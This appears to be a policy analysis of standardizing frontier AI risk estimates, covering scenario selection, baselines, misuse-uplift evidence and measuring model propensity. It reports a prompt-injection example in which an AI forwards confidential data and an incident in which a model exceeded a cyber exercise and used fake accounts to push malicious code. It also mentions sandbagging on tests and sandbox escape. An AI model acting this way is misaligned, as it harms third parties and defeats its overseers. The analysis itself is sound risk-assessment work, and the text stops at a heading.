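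No document defines separate levels of rigor for the same estimate. The Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and allows lighter tests during development than before release, but doesn't specify what a lighter test must include. Two narrower proposals could fill small parts of the table. STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluation results, and AI Assurance Levels is a scale for grading audits.

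### Standard or management process

The Code comes closest to being a standard already. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the Code's release, described it as turning the AI Act's high-level requirements into "concrete standards". Legally, the Code works much like the NRC's guide on acceptable PRAs. A company may comply in another way, but the European Commission draws on the Code when judging that alternative, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes.

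The Code can also be specific. It requires encryption of at least 256 bits for AI models in transit, and it defines the outside attackers that a developer's security must withstand. These attackers are comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A drafting committee could describe the attackers in a misuse scenario in the same way.

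However, the Code has no comparable detail on risk estimates. GovAI finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and that their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting biological uplift. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

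Two follow-up publications from the European Commission deal with the people who assess risk rather than the estimates they produce. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for risk and provides a detailed checklist. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Both subjects matter, but a well-qualified, independent team can still produce an estimate that nobody can check.

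The Code's rules on evaluations concern the quality of evidence, so the objection that these documents govern only management processes is too broad. The objection does hold for the step from test results to expected harm. For that step, the Code relies on the phrase "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what developers themselves accept as best. This wording lets expectations rise as the field improves, without a new draft. But until developers agree on a method for estimating the harm from a cyberattack, a reviewer has little basis for judging their estimates.

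In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the Code's chairs call the chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. That seems about right. The chapter is fairly complete as a standard for managing risk and partly complete as a standard for testing, but a committee would have to write most of the requirements for estimates.

### Measure 3.4 as a supporting requirement

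Measure 3.4 is far from a complete standard, because two developers can report the same rating for very different expected losses. Suppose both rate a cyber risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and both use "high" to mean a loss of €1 billion (all figures here are made up). If "unlikely" means 1 chance in 1,000 per year at the first company and 1 in 20 at the second, their expected losses are €1 million and €50 million a year.

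Numerical ranges do not necessarily solve the problem. A probability of 1–10% and a loss of €100 million to €1 billion would also fit the Code's format, but the expected loss could then be anywhere from €1 million (1% of €100 million) to €100 million (10% of €1 billion). The Code's example of this format also doesn't specify whether the percentage applies to one year or to the whole time the AI model is in use.

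The version below is an illustration and not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | For each scenario, STATE an upper value for the number of harmful events per year and for the harm per event. GIVE the units, the source of each value, and the reason why the true value is unlikely to be higher. |
| Category II | RANK the scenarios by expected harm per year. For the top scenarios that together make up 95% of the total, STATE a central estimate and a 90% range, both with and without the AI model. BASE them on evidence about the model and safeguards in use, and SHOW the calculation. Category I values may stand for the remaining scenarios. |

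Fixed units and a fixed period would show the difference between the two companies in the example. The named sources and the calculation would let a reviewer trace a figure back to a test, an incident record or an expert's judgment. Estimating the risk without the AI model would give a baseline, which Measure 3.4 does not mention. The choice of method would remain open, as it does in the nuclear standard.

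A developer can meet the rewritten requirement and still give a wrong number. A reviewer can confirm that the developer gave a reason for its upper value, but still has to judge whether the reason is sound. Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to justify their risk estimates but doesn't specify what a justification must contain.

The rewrite would also burden developers. A developer with no sound basis for an upper value could not claim even Category I for that scenario and would have to record the gap, whereas it could enter "moderate" under the wording of Measure 3.4.

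## Requirements for defining the scenarios to be modelled

A risk total depends on which scenarios it includes. If one developer models ransomware attacks on hospitals and another models phishing at banks, nobody can tell from the two totals which AI model is more dangerous, however careful the estimates. A standard can require developers to state how they searched for scenarios, explain why they left any out, and trace each remaining scenario step by step from the AI model's behavior to a harm. It can't prescribe a fixed list of scenarios, because AI models differ and attackers change their habits.

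*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that there is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, so risk estimates may be too low.

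### Searching by actor, target and attack type

The research group SaferAI has the most detailed procedure so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps. The first three are to choose scenarios, break them into parts and estimate the risk without AI. The later steps link benchmark scores to changes in those parts.

The search starts from lists that other organizations maintain. For actors, SaferAI uses the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top operations of the most capable states. It takes targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and attack types from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Combining the three gives 560 possible scenarios, which matches five levels of actor, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven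 attack types.

The method's main advantage for a standard is that a second team with the same lists would start from the same 560 combinations. But Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had to revise the lists when they applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They found that several attack types, such as phishing, were only single steps of an attack, so they added whole attacks such as ransomware. They also merged the sectors into four groups of targets, though another team might have merged them differently.

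They then narrowed down the combinations by favoring attacks that were common in the past and dropping unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers negligible help. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, which helps show whether AI lets attackers take on larger organizations.

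The rule about expected help is somewhat circular, since a risk model is supposed to find out where AI helps. The best AI systems of the time increased the modelled risk in only seven of the nine scenarios, although the team had expected some help in all of them. If the team had instead dropped a scenario where AI does help, the results would not reveal the mistake, because nobody models a dropped scenario. The rule about realism has a similar weakness, because hobbyists who could not attack a power grid in the past might be able to with AI.

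Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favors historically common attacks. It could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program. They argue that such new attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for one year, but a standard would have to state the time limit along with the argument.

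### Searching from the AI system outward

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with the AI system instead of the attacker. Its framework, PRA for AI, sorts the relevant features into four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors take each feature in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. They also examine pairs of features, and consider harm the system could cause both by performing well and by making mistakes.

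Assessors then trace each pathway forward from the system to a harm, or backward from a harm to its possible causes. In one of the framework's examples, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document, follows its hidden instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. A table of actors and targets might list this as data theft, which would show little of the AI system's part in it. Such a table also has no obvious place for harm without an attacker, unless the AI model itself counts as an actor.

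The framework favors breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one, and it uses broad bands to rate likelihood and severity. Murray and colleagues consider the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The framework also sets no fixed stopping point. Assessors decide when they have sampled enough and write down why, so two teams could stop at very different points and both comply.

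PRA for AI has its own grades, with shallow protocols that cover broad groups of features and deeper ones that cover individual features and their interactions. An organization chooses a protocol partly by how much time and expertise it has, whereas the decision at hand determines a nuclear owner's grade. An AI standard should follow the nuclear rule, because otherwise the developers with the smallest safety teams would face the lightest requirements.

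For misuse, the table of combinations is the better core requirement because a reviewer can count its rows. The search from the system outward is more useful as a second pass, done by different people. Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. Suppose, for illustration, that one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 15 may be about half of all there are. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams have found 25. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, since two teams of AI experts will tend to miss the same scenarios.

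### From a scenario to a baseline

SaferAI splits each misuse scenario into the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It separates actors from attempts because AI can increase both the number of people who attack and how often each of them does so.

The following ransomware example uses made-up numbers throughout. Criminals break into organizations' networks, lock the files and demand payment.

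| Factor, without the AI model | Made-up figure |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million |

The 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successes, and the baseline risk is $20 million a year. Fifty groups with 20 attempts each would give the same total, but an AI model that attracted ten new groups would then add twice as much risk. Developers should therefore report the factors as well as the product.

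An analyst could divide the 2% further, for instance into a 10% chance of getting into the network and a 20% chance of completing the attack from there. According to Murray and colleagues, narrower steps are easier for experts to estimate and to match with a test of the AI model, and they show where attackers usually fail.

Their case against finer steps is also strong. A written chain leaves out any route that nobody thought of, whereas an expert who judges the attack as a whole allows for many routes. Experts may also picture different methods for the same step, and the combined figure then describes no real attack. Each added estimate also raises the cost. Finally, the 20% in the example has to be the success rate among attackers who are already inside. These attackers are probably more skilled than average, so a figure for all attackers would be too low.

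In the cyber application, Murray and colleagues chose a middle level of detail. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, and generally kept a tactic only if failure there would end the attack. They split a tactic further only under certain conditions, for example when AI helps with some ways of carrying it out more than with others. They rejected detailed diagrams of attacks on one typical network because networks vary, data on specific networks are sparse, and the diagrams would require too many estimates. A standard could adopt the test that each step be necessary to the attack without fixing the number of steps.

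The baseline needs a definition. SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. Its figures come from security companies, government agencies, police and the trade press, and mostly date from before attackers widely used AI. Newer incident data will increasingly include AI-assisted attacks, so a baseline without AI will become harder to observe.

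A developer could instead compare its AI model with a world that already contains other companies' models. If those models had already raised the success rate in the example from 1% to 2%, using the $10 million baseline without any AI would attribute to the new model $10 million of damage that it did not cause. But if every developer included its rivals' models in the baseline, each could report a small addition while the combined risk kept growing. The standard should at least require developers to state which other AI models their baseline includes. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which an AI model escapes human control have no baseline in the usual sense.

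SaferAI also tested whether expert review catches bad baseline figures. The team changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. He disagreed with all three changed figures, and the team concluded that its process works, at least for cyber risks.

This is thin evidence, because there was only one expert and the team had warned him that some values might be false. His comments were also mild. When the team raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, he called the new range "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The largest change cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, which on its own would have lowered the estimated risk by 72%. He replied that he didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle. A reviewer without a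 warning might have let some of these figures pass. The test also covered only the numbers, so a committee could learn more by deleting a scenario from a list and seeing whether reviewers notice.

### Leaving scenarios out

Once the scenarios have rough numbers, a developer can drop the minor ones. A possible model is the nuclear screening rule, which sets limits of 1% for each contributor and 5% for everything dropped. In the text that Jung and colleagues reproduce, a contributor can meet a different test instead of the 1% limit if it adds less than one core-damage accident per 100 million reactor-years and less than one large early release of radioactive material per billion. The 5% limit applies in both cases.

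If the modelled total is $20 million a year, a developer could drop any scenario worth less than $200,000 (1%), as long as the dropped scenarios add up to no more than $1 million (5%). The 5% limit matters because the size of a scenario depends on how the analyst draws its boundaries. Without it, a developer could divide one scenario worth 10% of the total into twenty pieces of 0.5% each and drop them all under the 1% test.

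Both percentages refer only to the listed scenarios, and the true total risk is unknown. If an unlisted scenario caused $80 million of damage a year, the developer in the example could follow the rule and still model only a fifth of the risk. The nuclear rule has the same gap. At Fukushima, for example, the analysis left out tsunamis. But nuclear analysts start from a shared list of hazards, which ASME prints in an appendix to the standard. An AI standard could include a similar list of actors, targets and attack types.

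A single scenario could be judged against a fixed dollar limit without a total, but judging all the dropped scenarios together would still require one. The standard could also include a "leak" term, an allowance for routes to harm that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues describe this as normal practice but leave it out for simplicity. Any figure for it would be close to a guess, and a committee might do better to require an accurate label, such as "total of the modelled scenarios". Such a total isn't necessarily a lower bound on the risk. If the list is incomplete but the estimates on it are pessimistic, the total could be too low or too high.

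### Attackers who choose their route

The nuclear standard excludes deliberate attacks, and according to the standards catalog GlobalSpec, so does the sister standard for newer reactor types. A frontier AI standard has to include them, which makes scenarios harder to define. If attackers switch methods, screening scenarios by yearly damage can give badly wrong results.

Suppose one group, in addition to the 100 ransomware groups, uses a different kind of extortion (again with made-up numbers). It makes ten attempts a year, succeeds 1.5% of the time and causes $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $150,000 a year, about 0.7% of the total, so the developer may drop the scenario. New safeguards then make ransomware harder, and 40 of the 100 groups switch to the other method. With 41 groups using it, the expected damage from the dropped scenario rises to $6.15 million a year.

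Modellers could have seen the risk from the average damage per attempt, which is $20,000 for ransomware and $15,000 for the other method. The second method was rare because few groups had chosen it, even though it worked nearly as well. A screening rule for misuse should therefore use expected damage per attempt as well as per year. Damage per attempt also does not depend on the number of attackers, for which nobody knows a safe upper value.

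It is still only a rough guide, because criminals care about their own profit, not the victim's loss. The number of attackers may also rise with the chance of success. Murray and colleagues note that their risk models do not yet include this link.

### A sample requirement

The version below is an illustration, not existing text. Category I requires generic baseline figures rather than pessimistic ones because it is unclear whether a higher or lower baseline is more pessimistic. A baseline that is too high can make the AI model's contribution look smaller.

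| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | LIST the actors, targets and attack types considered, starting from published lists. STATE a reason for every combination left out. DESCRIBE each remaining scenario as a chain of necessary steps from the AI model's behavior to the harm. GIVE baseline figures for actors, attempts, success and damage, which may be industry-wide averages. |
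| Category II | Meet Category I, and SEARCH again, with different people, from the AI model's abilities, knowledge and access. EXPLAIN what happened to each scenario that only one search found. DROP a scenario for its size only if it makes up less than 1% of the modelled total, all such scenarios together make up less than 5%, and its expected damage per attempt is less than a tenth of the leading scenario's. BASE the baseline of each leading scenario on evidence about its own actors and targets, and STATE which other AI models it includes. |

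The 1% and 5% limits come from the nuclear rule, while the limit of a tenth is arbitrary and would need to be tested in trials. Scenarios without an attacker have no attempts to count, so they would need a different third test, perhaps based on how often the AI model has an opportunity to cause the harm.

One reason can cover many combinations, so several hundred omissions do not each need a separate reason. For example, SaferAI remarks that hobbyists will not typically attack well-guarded defense targets, which justifies omitting seven of the 560 combinations, one for each attack type.

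## Grades of evidence for estimating misuse uplift

In the ransomware example, criminals cause $20 million of damage a year without AI. Suppose they gain access to a new AI model that changes three of the four factors. The figures in the table are made up. The last column gives what the total yearly damage would be if the model had left that one factor unchanged.

| Factor | Without the AI model | With it | Ratio | Total if this factor had not changed |
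|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | $45 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | $36 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | $36 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $54 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 | |

The uplift is 2.7 times (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5), or $34 million a year. These figures assume that criminals can use all of the AI model's capabilities, with no safeguards.

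A standard has to grade the evidence for each of the three changes separately, because no single kind of evidence covers them all. Security testers could attack a practice network with and without the AI model to measure how much the model raises their success rate and how much time it saves. If a group is limited by time, shortening an attack from 5.2 weeks to about 3.5 would explain the rise from 10 attempts a year to 15. But no experiment can show how many people will take up ransomware because AI has made it easier.

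### Five kinds of evidence

The table orders evidence from weakest to strongest support for a claim about the size of uplift. The last two rows are nearly tied, because trials are better for success and speed while incident data are better for everything else.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Cost | Shelf life | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The AI model can't yet do the tasks that a step requires | High to build, low to rerun | Until AI models can do nearly all the tasks | High scores may not translate into help for real people |
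| Expert red-teaming | The AI model can give dangerous help in at least some cases | Specialists' time for each AI model | One AI model | No comparison group, so no rate |
| Expert elicitation | A rough number for any factor | Weeks or months of experts' time | As long as the experts' reasoning holds | Experts share the same mistaken assumption |
| Randomized trials | The AI model changes success or speed by this much, for these people and tasks | About $2 million for a large laboratory trial | Until clearly better AI models appear | Too few participants or too few successes |
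| Incident data | Attacks, attackers or losses have changed by this much | Low where records exist | Long, but always behind events | Arrives late, and other causes are hard to exclude |

Benchmarks used to be good at ruling out danger, because an AI model that knew less biology than biologists was unlikely to help anyone much. According to METR (2026), AI models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the scores can no longer rule out danger in this way. Benchmarks also aren't always cheaper than trials. METR puts the cost of one large laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new AI model, but most benchmarks become too easy within months.

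In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) treats this as valuable for proving that a dangerous ability exists, but not for showing that it helps people systematically. A red team might find a serious problem in an afternoon, but the developer would still not know whether it would raise criminals' success rate from 2% to 3% or to 20%.

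Records of real attacks are the only direct evidence on how many groups attack and how often. However, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI point out that little data exists on harm directly linked to AI. They describe one study that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, had experts identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. Incident data can also refute a risk model, but only after the AI model has been in use for a year or more. If a developer predicts a 2.7-fold rise in ransomware losses and losses stay flat, either the estimate was wrong or criminals have not taken up the AI model.

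Expert elicitation can produce an estimate where no trial or record exists, but the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence the experts have seen.

### From a benchmark task to a probability

In steps 4 and 5 of its six-step method, SaferAI used elicitation to turn benchmark scores into risk estimates. Step 4 is choosing key risk indicators. For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or were graded by an AI model. They kept two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, measured for Cybench by how long the fastest human team took.

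In step 5, experts estimate the chance that attackers succeed at a given step of the attack. They assume that the attackers succeeded at the previous step and have unrestricted access to an AI model that can complete a given benchmark task and all the easier ones. They answer similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lies between those two, and their reasons.

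This design is attractive because the experts' estimates can be reused for new AI models. A new model's developer runs the benchmarks, finds the hardest task the model can complete and looks up the experts' estimates for that task. The design's weak point is the link between the benchmark tasks and actual crimes. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, so the experts had to estimate those steps by extrapolating from exercises in breaking software.

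SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. The scenario had ten factors, with five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. They did this twice, discussing their disagreements in an online workshop between rounds. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI could raise their success rate by less than a fifth.

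The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, have a ceiling. In the running example, the number of groups is especially hard to estimate because trials can't measure it and experts are least likely to agree on it.

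Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from everyone else's, as they usually should. The correlation averaged only 0.38, and for individual experts it ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which implies that AI would hinder attackers, and another gave the same answer for all the tasks tied to one factor. A standard could require someone to check for both patterns before the second round, which would take almost no effort.

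### AI models as simulated experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can provide. SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same questions in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

On the ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and at most 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Such gaps arise easily because errors in quantities multiply. If the estimates for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage are each 30% too low, the total is 66% too low.

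Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth, and the human experts' estimates may well have been too high. But a Category I estimate has to be pessimistic, so a method that tends to give lower estimates than human experts is a poor way to produce it. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five are the same AI model. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model.

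This affects how far we can rely on SaferAI's main result, that modelled risk increased in seven of the nine scenarios. That result is for the best AI systems of October 2025, and the estimates were well above it for an AI able to complete every benchmark task. All four factors contributed, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more. However, human experts had estimated the uplift in only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, one cybersecurity expert checked the AI model's figures for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right, since their study is better evidence that the procedure can work than that any particular figure is correct.

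### Randomized trials in biology

The strongest uplift trials so far come from biology. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the largest one in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

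Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance.

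Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that participants with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further even when they did not finish, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

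Results were very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them. The study had 57 participants, fewer than the laboratory trial, and ten of them alternated between working with and without AI instead of being split at random.

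Both studies used leading AI models from 2025, yet one found an effect of about 1.4 and the other about 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study, and recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. A developer whose risk model used the fourfold gain on written problems as the gain in the laboratory would probably have greatly overstated the laboratory gain. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, which take place on computers, but a practice exercise still lacks defenders who respond.

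In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published the largest study by number of participants. They had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had internet search only, another had a pre-release AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model crossed the preset threshold for material uplift in one field, radiological weapons. Amazon then added protections, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

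Amazon set its thresholds in advance, which is good practice because it stops a developer from deciding afterwards how much uplift is material. But its rule was strict, counting uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. With fewer than 50 people per group in each field, real uplift could easily fail one of these conditions. Because the rule guards against false alarms, it is a poor fit for a pessimistic estimate, which has to guard against missed dangers. The scores are also expert judgments of plans that nobody carried out.

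### Experts' forecasts of the laboratory result

The Active Site trial also offers a rare check on expert elicitation. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters with a record of accurate predictions, to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
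|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off on both success rates, but the ratio of their two medians was closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' was. In a risk model, errors like the virologists' would inflate the baseline, while errors in the ratio would distort the uplift, so a panel may need different people to estimate each. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups are noisy.

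Parry and colleagues then asked how much a larger effect would raise real-world risk. If a future trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus only roughly double the forecast risk, since other obstacles remain. Developers should therefore apply a trial's ratio only to the step that the trial tested, not to a risk model's final estimate.

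### What a null result leaves open

A null result often means only that the study was too small to detect uplift, not that there was none. Active Site planned its trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies that were even smaller, with 8 to 10 participants. If nobody succeeds in a group of ten, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If an AI model tripled the success rate from 5% to 15%, a group of ten using the model would still have no successes about one time in five.

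*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises a similar objection to the uplift figures that developers have published for successive AI models. The figures come from small samples and lack confidence intervals, so an apparent rise toward a doubling and a later drop with Claude Opus 4.6 may both be noise. The drop could also have occurred because the model recognized the trial and held back.

Even a large trial covers only the AI models in it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were at work. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models, concentrating on one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went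 on to succeed, which suggested that poor manual technique was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, of whom 41% succeeded.

Much of the failure therefore began with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A new trial might still not find large uplift, since people who chose the wrong materials might have failed later anyway. Parry's forecasters, who knew the 2025 result but not this analysis, expected only 7% of participants using AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat. But the upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 AI models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case.

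A null result can be useful if a developer enters it as an interval. Suppose a trial of the ransomware AI model gave the same interval for the success rate as Active Site's pooled estimate, 0.74 to 2.62. With the other made-up figures unchanged, the expected damage would be between about $27 million and $94 million a year. The trial's result would not be statistically significant, but the top of the range would be nearly five times the baseline.

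An old trial can sometimes stand in for a new one. If participants failed because the AI model gave wrong advice at one step, and the new AI model does no better on tests of that step, the old result is probably still informative. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly recommends new uplift studies after significant advances in capability, not after every minor update.

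### A sample requirement for uplift

The version below is an illustration, not existing text. It calls for details of each trial because the word "uplift" alone conveys little. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label for studies because it specifies neither the study design nor the quantity estimated.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
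|---|---|
| Category I | For each factor, STATE an upper value with the AI model in use, and the benchmark results or other evidence behind it. ASSUME that the AI model removes the difficulty of any step for which no test shows otherwise. GIVE a reason why the true number of attackers and attempts is unlikely to be higher. DO NOT rely on AI-simulated experts alone. |
| Category II | RANK the factors by how far the total would fall if the AI model left each one unchanged. For those that dominate, USE direct evidence: a comparison of people with and without the AI model for success and speed, or incident data for the number of attackers and the damage. REPORT the participants' skills, their number, the tasks, the AI models and the interval. USE a trial of an older AI model only if the new one does no better on tests of the steps where participants failed. DO NOT enter a non-significant result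 as zero uplift. Category I values may stand for the remaining factors. |

The 2% success rate used earlier combines a 10% chance of getting into the network with a 20% chance of completing the attack from there. If the developer has not tested the second step, Category I requires it to assume that step always succeeds, which raises the overall rate to 10%. With 120 groups making 15 attempts each, the estimate rises from $54 million a year to $180 million. A developer that finds this too high has a reason to pay for that test. Under Category II, it would need direct evidence on success and attempts, the two factors that matter most, but could still use an upper value for the number of groups.

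A factor could not meet Category II if no direct evidence for it can exist before release, as with a new kind of attacker. The drafters could accept expert elicitation instead, with two rounds, written reasons and a check of the experts' accuracy on questions with known answers. They would have to label it as a substitute, because otherwise developers would soon claim that direct evidence was impossible for nearly every factor.

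Timing is a harder obstacle than money. Developers often have only days or weeks between the end of training and release, while a trial like Active Site's takes months, and Active Site's took four people more than a year to set up. METR's commentary proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several AI models, to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Adding another model to such a trial costs little once the participants are there, so developers could share the expense. But the scheme depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot do that, so it should have its Category II evidence before release.

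## Whether a model's propensity to misbehave can be quantified to a standard

Uplift concerns people who use an AI model to do harm. AI models also cause harm that nobody asked for, especially when they work as agents, which carry out long tasks with access to files, networks and accounts. To estimate this risk, a risk model needs the AI model's propensity, which is its rate of harmful behavior per opportunity. Developers can measure this rate fairly well for some narrow behaviors, but they may not be able to measure it at all for those that would do the most damage, because the AI model may recognize the test and act differently.

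### Situation, opportunity and number of trials

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

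This incident can be used to estimate a propensity because it has a defined situation (a security exercise without safeguards), an opportunity (the open internet connection) and a count of trials. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. This rate is of little use for estimating how often the same model would misbehave while summarizing a contract.

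A risk model multiplies the propensity by the number of opportunities. Suppose an agent runs a million times a year, 1% of those runs offer a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment that limits what it can reach), and the agent takes that way out 3% of the time. It would then escape 300 times a year. A developer that applied the 3% to every run would predict 30,000 escapes. A developer that divided the 300 escapes by all million runs would report a propensity of 0.03%, which would be far too low for a customer whose sandbox has many more gaps.

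### What a test without failures can prove

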